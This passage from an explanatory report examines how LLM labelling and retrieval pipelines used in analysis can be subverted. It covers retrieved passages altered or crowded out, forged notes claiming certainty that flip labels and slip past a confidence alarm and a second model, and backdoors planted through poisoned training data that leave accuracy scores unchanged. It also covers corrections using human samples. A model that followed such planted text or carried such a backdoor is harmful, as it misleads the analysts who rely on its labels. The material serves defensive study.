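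*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how a model responds to false text it has received. Fasolino retrieved three passages per question, altered facts in some of them, and then gave them to a small version of Llama 3.1. The *fooled rate* was the share of previously correct answers that became incorrect or turned into refusals.

| Altered passages out of three | Fooled rate | Answers that repeated an altered fact | Answers that declined to commit |
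|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

One altered passage did considerable damage even alongside two unaltered ones. The model often stopped answering instead of adopting the false fact, so "fooled" is a misleading word for much of this damage. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on 37 different questions, and the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%.

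Fasolino also gave the model three true but irrelevant passages, with instructions to answer only from them. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any passages, and with permission to use its own knowledge, it had answered 84% correctly. An attacker might therefore be able to keep an analyst from finding anything by filling the top places in the ranking with harmless, irrelevant material, without planting a convincing lie.

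### What falls below the cut-off

When an analysis covers only the top 500 documents in a ranking, each planted document that enters the top 500 pushes another one out. If thirty planted posts about faulty wiring get in, the documents that would have ranked 471 to 500 are left out. If one of those is the only interview with a witness who saw someone carrying petrol, it won't be analysed, even if none of the planted posts mentions or contradicts it.

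Shorter lists make this displacement easier. Thirty posts take up only 6% of a list of 500, but five could fill every place in a system that gives the model five passages. But a short list can also exclude the attacker's own document. In Yin and colleagues' product experiment, passing on five reranked candidates instead of ten reduced attack success by 4.6 percentage points on average, and by 17 points for one attack.

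An attacker who controls the document they want hidden can also alter it. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes attacks that change a document so that retrieval software no longer places it with other texts on its subject. A company could use this to hide an inspection report that it has to publish. The arsonist's friends couldn't use it to hide a newspaper's article, because they can't edit the article, so they would have to crowd it out with other documents.

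Either way, the analyst sees no error. Reading all eighty documents behind the summary would reveal that the summary had left out petrol, but not that the ranking had removed documents about it. The nDCG for the top ten may not change either, since it isn't affected by a document falling from place 500 to place 501.

The missing document also remains in the archive, so a later reviewer who finds it may conclude that the analyst had the evidence and ignored it, unless the pipeline recorded the ranking. One of the tests described later traces a wrong answer to the documents that caused it, but it starts from the documents the model received and would miss any that ranked below the cut-off.

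## How ordinary and planted labelling errors change a result

After the ranking, the model labels the documents and the analyst counts the labels. The analyst often uses the counts to compare groups, for instance to see whether posts from one district mention arson more often than posts from another. The effect of wrong labels on that comparison depends on how many there are, in which direction they are wrong and in which group they occur. One wrong label among thousands hardly matters, but ordinary errors alone can change the result.

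### Errors that nobody planted

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often ordinary labelling errors change a finding. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies, such as recognising hate speech or deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers then set up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos or tweets with and without a certain word. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with the models' labels. A difference counted as *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

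About 31% of the conclusions drawn from the best models' labels were wrong, as were about half of those drawn from the smallest models' labels. Each figure is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o, for example, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it another 4% of the time. Random labels would have scored 53% on the same measure, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing. Even when GPT-4o found a difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the human-label figure in only 2.7% of cases.

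The risk ran from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as judging ideology. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. On several tasks, models led to wrong conclusions more often than a simulation with the same score but randomly scattered errors. This suggests that the models' errors cluster in ways that distort comparisons. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise reports that models with similar headline scores can differ enough to affect scientific conclusions.

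The 31% needs some qualification. It includes cases where the p-value was, for example, 0.04 with the human labels and 0.06 with the model's. The false-positive rate approached 70% for results near the significance threshold, and two careful teams of human labellers would probably disagree on some of those too. The models tested are also old by now.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give a more favourable picture of newer models. They labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, as did 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Disagreement was concentrated on texts that also divided the humans, so some apparent model errors may reflect texts with no single right label.

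Ambiguity probably explains only part of Baumann and colleagues' result, because they removed texts on which their human labellers disagreed. It may explain more in the many datasets that had only one labeller per text, where ambiguous texts couldn't be identified by disagreement. Even high agreement doesn't show that the remaining errors fall equally on the groups an analyst wants to compare.

### Choosing a model for its answer

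The errors so far were accidental, but Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying many models and prompts and reporting only the run with the desired answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Some combination hid a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reversed one in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

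Much of the 94.4% comes from the number of attempts. Each task had 18 models and at least five prompts, giving at least 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 94.4% therefore shows how little a single reported run proves, but it doesn't measure how bad the models are.

The prompt's level of detail and use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain. Yet a few rewordings were enough to manufacture results, probably because rewording a prompt affects which conclusions are wrong more than how many are. The researchers recommend that analysts register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

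This kind of manipulation is open only to the person who runs the analysis, since an outsider can't choose the analyst's prompt.

### How error rates change a comparison

Two numbers describe how a labeller makes mistakes on a yes-or-no label. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that it labels positive. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. If the true rate in a group is *p*, the labeller will on average report the rate

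$$r = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The first part of the sum is the positives it finds, and the rest is the negatives it wrongly includes.

Suppose the labeller is equally good on groups A and B. Subtracting one group's reported rate from the other's gives

$$r_A - r_B = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

If a labeller has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, the measured difference between their rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). True rates of 12% and 10% then appear as 15.2% and 13.5%, so both are too high, but the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.7. Error rates that are equal across groups make a real difference easier to miss. They don't create a difference on average, and they can't reverse one unless the labeller performs worse than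 chance.

Differential error has no such limit. If the true rate is *p* in both groups but the labeller treats them differently, the reported difference is

$$r_A - r_B = (Se_A - Se_B)\,p + (Sp_B - Sp_A)(1 - p)$$

The measured difference between two groups can be well above zero even when the groups are identical, if the labeller's sensitivity or specificity differs between them. For a label that truly applies to 10% of items, a one-point gap in specificity shifts the result nine times as far as a one-point gap in sensitivity, because there are nine times as many negatives as positives to mislabel.

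*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to what the analyst is studying. In a comparison of two equal groups, the bias is limited but can still be large. Among 10,000 documents, 95% accuracy allows 500 errors. If all of them were false positives in one group of 5,000, that group's rate would rise by ten percentage points.

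### One hundred planted labels

Suppose an analyst compares 5,000 posts from the east of a city with 5,000 from the west and has a model mark the ones that threaten violence. The true rate is 10% in both areas. The model has the error rates above, so in each area it correctly marks 450 of the 500 threatening posts and wrongly marks 225 of the 4,500 harmless ones. In total, it marks 675 posts, or 13.5%, as threatening in each area.

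Now someone adds crafted text to harmless posts from the east, and the model marks 100 more of them as threatening. The eastern rate rises to 15.5%. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{0.155 - 0.135}{\sqrt{0.145 \times 0.855 \times \left(\frac{1}{5000} + \frac{1}{5000}\right)}} \approx 2.8$$

The 0.145 is the reported rate for both districts combined. A *z* of 2.8 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 comparisons. Most analysts would report this as a solid finding. The attacker changed 1% of the labels, but changing 69 labels would have been enough to bring the *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

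| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reported rate before the attack | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Reported rate after the attack | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| Sensitivity after the attack | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity after the attack | 92.8% | 95% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 92.5% | 94.5% |

Accuracy across all 10,000 posts falls from 94.5% to 93.5%, a drop too small to cause alarm. The table uses average counts. In real batches the counts would vary, and 100 planted labels would produce a significant result about four times in five.

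Hiding a real difference can take even less tampering. If the true rates are 12% in the east and 10% in the west, the model's labels give rates of 15.2% and 13.5%, with a *p*-value of about 0.016. An attacker who makes the model miss 17 threatening posts from the east raises the *p*-value above 0.05. But to plan this, the attacker would have to know that the result was close to the threshold, which an outsider rarely does.

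The calculation is the same if nobody attacked the pipeline and the model misreads a slang word common in the east. The analyst has to audit the mislabelled posts to tell an attack from an ordinary error, as a later section describes.

### Crafted text against labelling models

Whether an attacker could plant 100 labels depends on how often crafted text changes a label. In the security-log tests described earlier, a forged note from a senior colleague changed a small, old model's label for 68% of malicious entries. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested newer systems on news articles. Each system assigned every article to one of four topics and returned a probability for each topic. For every article, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random as the attacker's target, then added text naming it. They used five kinds of text, each in three positions.

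Across five systems, the crafted text produced the target label in 15% to 54% of the cases where the system hadn't already chosen it. In another experiment, the researchers ended each of 200 new articles with a short forged note about its category. In a second version, they added one sentence claiming that the label was certain. They had written that sentence by hand, without testing it on any model.

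They also tried a simple alarm that goes off when the system's highest probability is unusually low. They set it so that at most 5% of a separate set of unaltered articles would trigger it.

| System | Label changed, plain note | Of these, missed by the alarm | Label changed, note claiming certainty | Of these, missed by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
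| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

If the same rates held for posts as for these articles, an attacker would need about 370 posts with the plain note, or about 100 with the note claiming certainty, to get 100 planted labels from Kimi-K3. None of the prompts told the systems to disregard instructions in the articles, so these rates are for undefended labellers. In the log tests, marking the fields as data made forged notes much less effective at changing labels.

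Asking a second model didn't help, because it gave the same false label in 99% to 100% of the cases where the note claiming certainty had changed the first model's answer. Rewording the question and shuffling the options didn't help either. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to decide which texts people should review. That should work for ambiguous texts, but it can miss crafted text, which can make several models agree on the wrong label.

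Wu and Lim (2026) found almost the opposite for a different task. In *Decision Hijacking*, they attacked Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of options, in 510 cases where it had to select an action. Malicious content shifted the probabilities but rarely made Jev choose the attacker's action. Refining the attacks using Jev's own scores raised the success rate only from 1.8% to 3.5%. The results may differ because a false topic is a more plausible answer for a news article than an unrelated action is for a user's request.

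An attack can also change a label without producing the one the attacker wanted. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested 30 decision models and found that attacks caused wrong decisions more often than they caused the intended ones. Changing "arson" to any other label is enough for an attacker who only wants fewer "arson" labels, but an attacker who wants more "electrical" labels needs the model to choose that specific label.

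Using label names that the attacker doesn't know may not protect a labeller. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, replaced "positive" and "negative" with other pairs of words when models labelled 200 film reviews under attack. Pairs with a similar meaning, such as "good" and "bad", beat the original labels in only three of nine model configurations.

Writers can also mislead a labeller without giving it commands. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) finds that even strong commercial moderation models remain highly vulnerable when a poster repeatedly rewords harmful content, and that tests with a fixed set of posts understate the problem. These posters only want to keep their posts online, but if one community has become good at evading moderation, a similar model used for labelling will have lower sensitivity there, and a study comparing communities will undercount that community's abuse relative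 to the others.

### Correcting the count with human labels

Statisticians have developed ways to combine a model's labels on all the documents with human labels on a random sample. One is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for any machine-learning system. To estimate a rate, the analyst measures how far the model is off in the sample and subtracts that from the model's overall figure:

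$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

Here *f* is the model's label, *Y* is the human label, *N* is the number of documents with only a model label and *n* is the size of the sample. In the eastern posts, the planted and ordinary errors together make the model's rate 5.5 points too high, and a random sample will show this on average. Subtracting 5.5 points from the eastern rate of 15.5% gives a corrected rate of 10%. Subtracting 3.5 points from the western rate of 13.5% also gives 10%, so the false difference between the regions disappears.

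*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, builds a corrected label for each document, which the analyst can then use in more complicated analyses:

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - g)$$

In this formula, *g* is the human label predicted from the model's label and other information. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the document would enter the sample.

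Suppose crafted text has made the model mark ten harmless posts as threatening. For simplicity, *g* is the model's label, which is 1 for each post. If people check one post in ten, *π* is 0.1. The nine unchecked posts keep the label 1, and the checked post gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), which is −9. The ten labels add up to zero, the correct number of threatening posts. A label of −9 makes no sense for a single post, but the method only uses these values in sums and averages.

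The correction works the same way whether the model's errors come from slang, a poor prompt, a hidden instruction or poisoned training data. An attacker cannot keep the planted errors out of the sample if the analyst draws it at random after the documents have arrived. The method requires every document to have a known chance, greater than zero, of entering the sample, and the people who check the sampled documents must label them correctly.

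Egami and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts that a model had labelled as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. Counting the model's labels directly gave a share of misinformation that was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true share 95% of the time, contained it 0.6% of the time. After correction with 100 human labels, they contained it 96% of the time. The human labels alone gave almost equally reliable intervals and a typical error of 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the combination, so the model's labels added only a little.

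### What the corrections cost

The corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one because it relies on a much smaller sample. In prediction-powered inference, the 95% interval for a rate extends in each direction by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The first fraction contains the variance of the model's errors, and the second contains the variance of its labels. The first is usually larger because *n* is small.

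Suppose people label 500 posts from each district, a tenth of the total. After the attack, the corrected difference between east and west has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the human labels alone and 1.4 for the uncorrected model labels. If the true rates were 12% and 10% and nobody had attacked the pipeline, the uncorrected comparison would detect the difference about two-thirds of the time, and the corrected one less than a quarter of the time. The correction therefore protects against false differences but misses many small real ones unless people label more posts.

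Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 37 tasks. One correction they tested was confidence-driven inference, a method from *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) that sends people more of the documents the model is unsure about. With 100 human labels, it cut false positives to the intended 5%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction left them at 30% to 38%. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

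Baumann and colleagues found that, on average, 1,000 human labels used alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any combination with model labels. This counts against methods that add model labels to get more out of human ones. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that one such method, design-based supervised learning, had lower error than human labels alone in almost every comparison, although some anomalies remained unexplained. That study measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether a significance test gave the right result. Many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets were also small, and human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which left the model little to add.

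*PPI++* (2023) notes that when the model is inaccurate, the original prediction-powered method can give wider confidence intervals than using human labels alone. It addresses this by automatically adjusting how much weight the model's labels receive.

### When the human sample doesn't help

Analysts can lose the protection if, to save effort, they check only the labels on which the model has low confidence. The forged notes claiming certainty produced very confident labels, so this check would miss them and the correction would not account for their errors. Confidence-driven inference avoids this by giving every document a known, nonzero chance of selection. However, a confident planted label would still rarely enter the sample and would be weighted heavily when it did, which makes the estimate unstable.

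The basic form of prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample and the remaining documents come from the same source in the same proportions, so a sample that people labelled in March can't correct for text that someone planted in April. Analysts also shouldn't keep checking until they like the answer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary intervals generally lose their guarantee when the results determine when the checking stops, and develops intervals that remain valid in that case.

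Human checkers may be wrong too. A forged moderator's note that misleads the model could also mislead a tired student with 400 posts left to label. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds an expert who rechecks a random part of the human sample. In the paper's simulations, this kept the intervals valid and reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the ordinary human labels contained useful information.

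The expert's labels then have to be right. Each document in the human sample must also have some chance of going to the expert, including those on which the first labellers agreed. Many teams send an expert only the disagreements, but if a note misleads two labellers in the same way, they agree and the expert never sees the document.

Correct labelling doesn't help if the documents themselves are false. Suppose that, instead of altering harmless posts, the attacker invents 100 threatening posts and publishes them under eastern accounts. Human readers will label them as threatening, and so will the model most of the time. Those labels are right about the text, so the correction has no error to remove. Even if experts read all 10,100 posts and made no mistakes, they would count 600 threats among 5,100 eastern posts and 500 among 5,000 western ones. That is 11.8% against 10%, with a *p*-value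 of about 0.004. The analyst would need to know where the posts came from to discover that nobody in the east had made those 100 threats.

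## How poisoned training data biases the model that does the sorting

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can bias the model before it receives any documents to sort. Unlike the attacks described so far, this doesn't require tampering with the documents, so an analyst could read every one without finding anything wrong.

### How a name becomes a trigger

During fine-tuning, a program gives the model one example after another, compares its answer with the label in the training set, and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. In the simplest kind of classifier, which has one weight per word, the weight of each word in the example changes by

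$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - p)$$

Here *y* is the label (say 1 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious"), *p* is the probability of "benign" that the model gave, and *η* is a small number that sets how fast the model learns. A language model has billions of weights and no single weight for a word, but a bigger mistake still generally leads to a bigger correction.

Suppose an attacker adds security alerts to the training set that report a password-stealing program on the computer of a user called Alice, all labelled benign. The model gives each alert a 2% chance of being benign, so *y − p* is 0.98, and the weights of "Alice" and the program's name both rise steeply. Other users' alerts about the same program are labelled malicious and push the program's weight back down, but nothing lowers the weight of "Alice" if the training set has no correctly labelled attacks on her computer. After enough examples,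 her name outweighs the evidence of an attack, while the model treats other users' alerts much as before. Security researchers call such a hidden, trigger-activated behaviour a *backdoor*.

### Wrong labels and right ones

An inspector reading the training set could notice a password-stealing program labelled benign. To avoid this, an attacker can keep the labels correct and alter the texts, or select texts that serve the attack. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. *SAGE* (2026) notes that it survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the example of a political party that floods the internet with positive articles about its cause. The articles really are positive, but a model trained on them to recognise opinions may learn to treat mentions of the cause as a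 sign of approval.

Either method can involve a trigger, which doesn't have to be a strange word. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses features of writing style as triggers, so that the poisoned examples resemble the rest of the training set. The distinction between right and wrong labels isn't sharp. Fendley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, propose measuring correctness by whether a person would give the examples the same labels.

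Correct labels weaken the attack. If the model already gives an article a 98% chance of being positive, *y − p* is only 0.02, and the trigger gains about a fiftieth of what it gained from the mislabelled alert. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) makes the same point and finds that attackers can recover much of the lost strength by using examples the model is unsure about.

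In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model that grades other models' answers from 1 to 5, and the effect depended heavily on which training examples they altered. They put a rare word into 10% of the examples, then had the model grade 80 answers containing that word. Before the poisoning, none of the 80 got top marks. One did after the researchers added the word only to examples that already deserved a 5, although the average grade rose from 1.3 to 2.3. Twenty got top marks when they added the word to random examples and changed those grades to 5, and 75 did when they used only examples with lower grades and changed them all to 5.

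Someone who can only publish web pages is mostly limited to the weakest of these attacks, because other people choose the labels. A dishonest annotator can change labels, and someone who offers a ready-made model for download can carry out all of these attacks.

### Genuine alerts about one user

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure site that sorts its alerts with a locally run model. The team finds a fine-tuned version of that model with a better benchmark score and installs it. The version's publisher has trained it to dismiss alerts about someone named Alice.

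To test this, the researchers made 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They then added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, all labelled benign, which made up about 9% of the enlarged set. They used another 100 malicious alerts about Alice as the targeted test. They fine-tuned two open models on the clean data and on the poisoned data.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
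|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | No fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every attack on Alice's computer. They also scored more than four times as high on ordinary alerts as the untuned models, so a team that compared only those two versions would probably install the poisoned one. A team that had also trained a clean version might have become suspicious, at least with Llama, whose poisoned version scored 13 points lower than the clean one.

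But the models may not have learned anything about Alice in particular. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and never labelled one of her attacks benign. If 17.3% of the ordinary test alerts were malicious, a model that always answered "malicious" would produce those results, and one that always answered "benign" would score 82.7%. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, despite their different sizes and designs. The training data would have encouraged them to answer "benign", since 950 of the 1,100 labels were "benign", including 100 of the 250 on alerts that described an attack.

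Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models labelled other users' malicious alerts, so it's unclear whether the poison had a targeted effect or broke the models generally. If the models dismissed those alerts too, the security team could discover the problem by testing one known attack on any computer.

Even without poisoning, the Qwen model dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so a single dismissed alert would give investigators almost no evidence of whether somebody had tampered with the model.

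### What average accuracy can hide

Tong and colleagues provide better evidence that ordinary scores can stay the same. They poisoned 10% of the training data of a small safety filter, which labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy on ordinary requests was 92.72% before the poisoning and 92.74% after. When the trigger was present, the share of unsafe requests it labelled as safe rose from 45% to 83%. The filter was evidently already poor at these requests, but no one could have told from its ordinary score that it had become much worse.

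A poisoned labeller can score almost as well as a clean one when few test items contain the trigger. Suppose an analyst tests a labeller on 1,000 items, two of which contain the trigger. A clean model gets 950 right, including those two. A poisoned version that mislabels both but is otherwise identical gets 948 right. Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.8%, which is the largest drop that errors on two items can cause.

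With *s* as the share of test items that contain the trigger, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1 - s)\,A_{other} + s\,A_{trigger}$$

so the most that the trigger can take away is *s*. Chance alone moves the score by more than that. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a random test set of 1,000 items gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A larger test set has a smaller margin, but the loss stays at 0.2 points unless trigger cases also become more common. If only one item in 10,000 contains the trigger, about nine out of ten test sets of this size will contain none, and the measured loss will be exactly zero.

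Testing the model on fifty known attacks on Alice's computer would expose the failure immediately. But the attacker needs to know only one user's name, while the analyst would have to think of testing Alice among what may be thousands of users.

### About 250 documents

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for someone to read at least in part. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text from across the web, uses far too much for that. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

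For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

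The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by *perplexity*, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

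Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, though further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. In the other, fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

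These results don't show that 250 documents can bias a model's labels. Gibberish, a change of language and a missing refusal are all conspicuous, whereas a poisoned labeller would have to give a plausible wrong answer about a few items and behave normally on the rest. The pretrained models also never went through the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gibberish would have survived it. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the research, says the results cover "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and that it is unclear whether they extend to more complex ones.

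An older experiment, cited by Souly and colleagues, comes closer to biased labelling because it changed how a model judged text. In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make the model T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. However, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data.

### More complicated behaviour and quieter bias

Two studies from 2026 followed poisoned pretraining data through later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into assistants that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the assistant run the attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared.

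When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

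But 0.1% of the text is around 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is a far weaker effect than Souly and colleagues got with 250 documents. The comparison is loose, because one team measured the behaviour after the later training and the other before it, but it's still a good reason not to treat 250 as a universal number.

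For an analyst, the file path matters more than the command, because the victim's own files supplied the trigger and the attacker didn't have to put anything into the material that the model later processed. The attack worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, as long as they contained the company's name. If a labeller's trigger is the name of a person or a warehouse, every genuine document about that person or warehouse will set it off, and searching the batch for crafted text will find nothing.

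Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a bias that needs no trigger. They trained models on text that included planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%.

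Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect. The same two models ended up 2.6 and 2.3 points above a clean model, which could be noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test items. Of these pretraining experiments, this one is closest to the subtle bias an analyst would worry about, and it suggests that ordinary later training removes much of it. The smallest model, at the higher dose, still kept about 40% of its bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their triggered command survived better in larger models.

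Graf and colleagues also estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. About 3.4% of web pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate is based on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

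### When a pipeline trains on its own labels

An outsider may find it easier to influence the data an analysis team collects to fine-tune its own labeller. In the comparison of threatening posts from two parts of a city, crafted text made the model label 100 harmless eastern posts as threatening. If the team uses each month's labels to train the next month's model, those posts become training examples with flipped labels, even though the attacker never had direct access to the training set.

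If the posts share a feature, such as the name of a neighbourhood, the new model may learn to associate that name with threats and then mislabel honest posts from the neighbourhood that contain no crafted text. Deleting the original 100 posts no longer helps, and the new model's mistakes go into the following month's training set. Instructions stored in an assistant's memory, which the next section covers, can also outlast the document they came from, but somebody can at least find and delete the stored text.

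A team that trains only on labels the model gave with high confidence would still keep the wrong labels caused by forged notes claiming certainty. A large volume of clean labels may not protect the model either, even if only 100 of the 10,000 labels saved in a month (1%) are planted. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, adding clean examples hardly weakened the attack. Those tests involved a different behaviour, so they suggest a risk here but don't measure it.

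Corrections by analysts are better training data, provided that the analysts check the labels. Many labels will go unchecked, and if the software treats those as approved, any mistakes in them become confirmed examples. Reports have the same weakness. If analysts reuse the assistant's output in most of them, as in the university security centre, a model trained on those reports would learn largely from the previous model's output.

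An attacker can poison the training data even when analysts' corrections are accurate. Suppose someone with access to Alice's account sets off a long series of false alarms there. Analysts rightly correct each one to "benign", and the training set fills up with harmless alerts about Alice and contains no attacks on her. Correctly labelled poison usually has little effect because the model's predictions are already close to the labels, so *y − p* is small. Here *y − p* is large every time, because people correct a label only when the model was wrong.

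These examples are inferred from how fine-tuning works, and the strength of the effect in a real pipeline would depend on how much the team reuses and how often it retrains. Graf and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that false claims can pass through a model into new training data. Developers sometimes have one model rewrite web pages before training another on them. In their test, this rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Summaries that are stored and later used as training data would be filtered in a similar way, so lies that read like ordinary prose would be more likely to survive.

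To undo the damage, the team needs an earlier model to restore and a record of which documents produced which training labels. The record should also show whether a person checked each label or the software assumed approval. Without this record, the tests described later for tracing a wrong answer to poisoned examples lack most of the data they need, especially if whoever wrote the crafted posts has deleted them.

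## Hidden instructions found in papers, CVs, court filings and web pages

People have hidden instructions for AI models in research papers, CVs, court filings and links on company websites. Most wanted a kind review, an interview, a favourable ruling or a recommendation. None of the cases below targeted an intelligence analyst, but any model that summarises or labels these documents would read the same hidden text. In nearly all of the cases, there is evidence that someone tried to influence a model, but not that it worked.

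### Research papers

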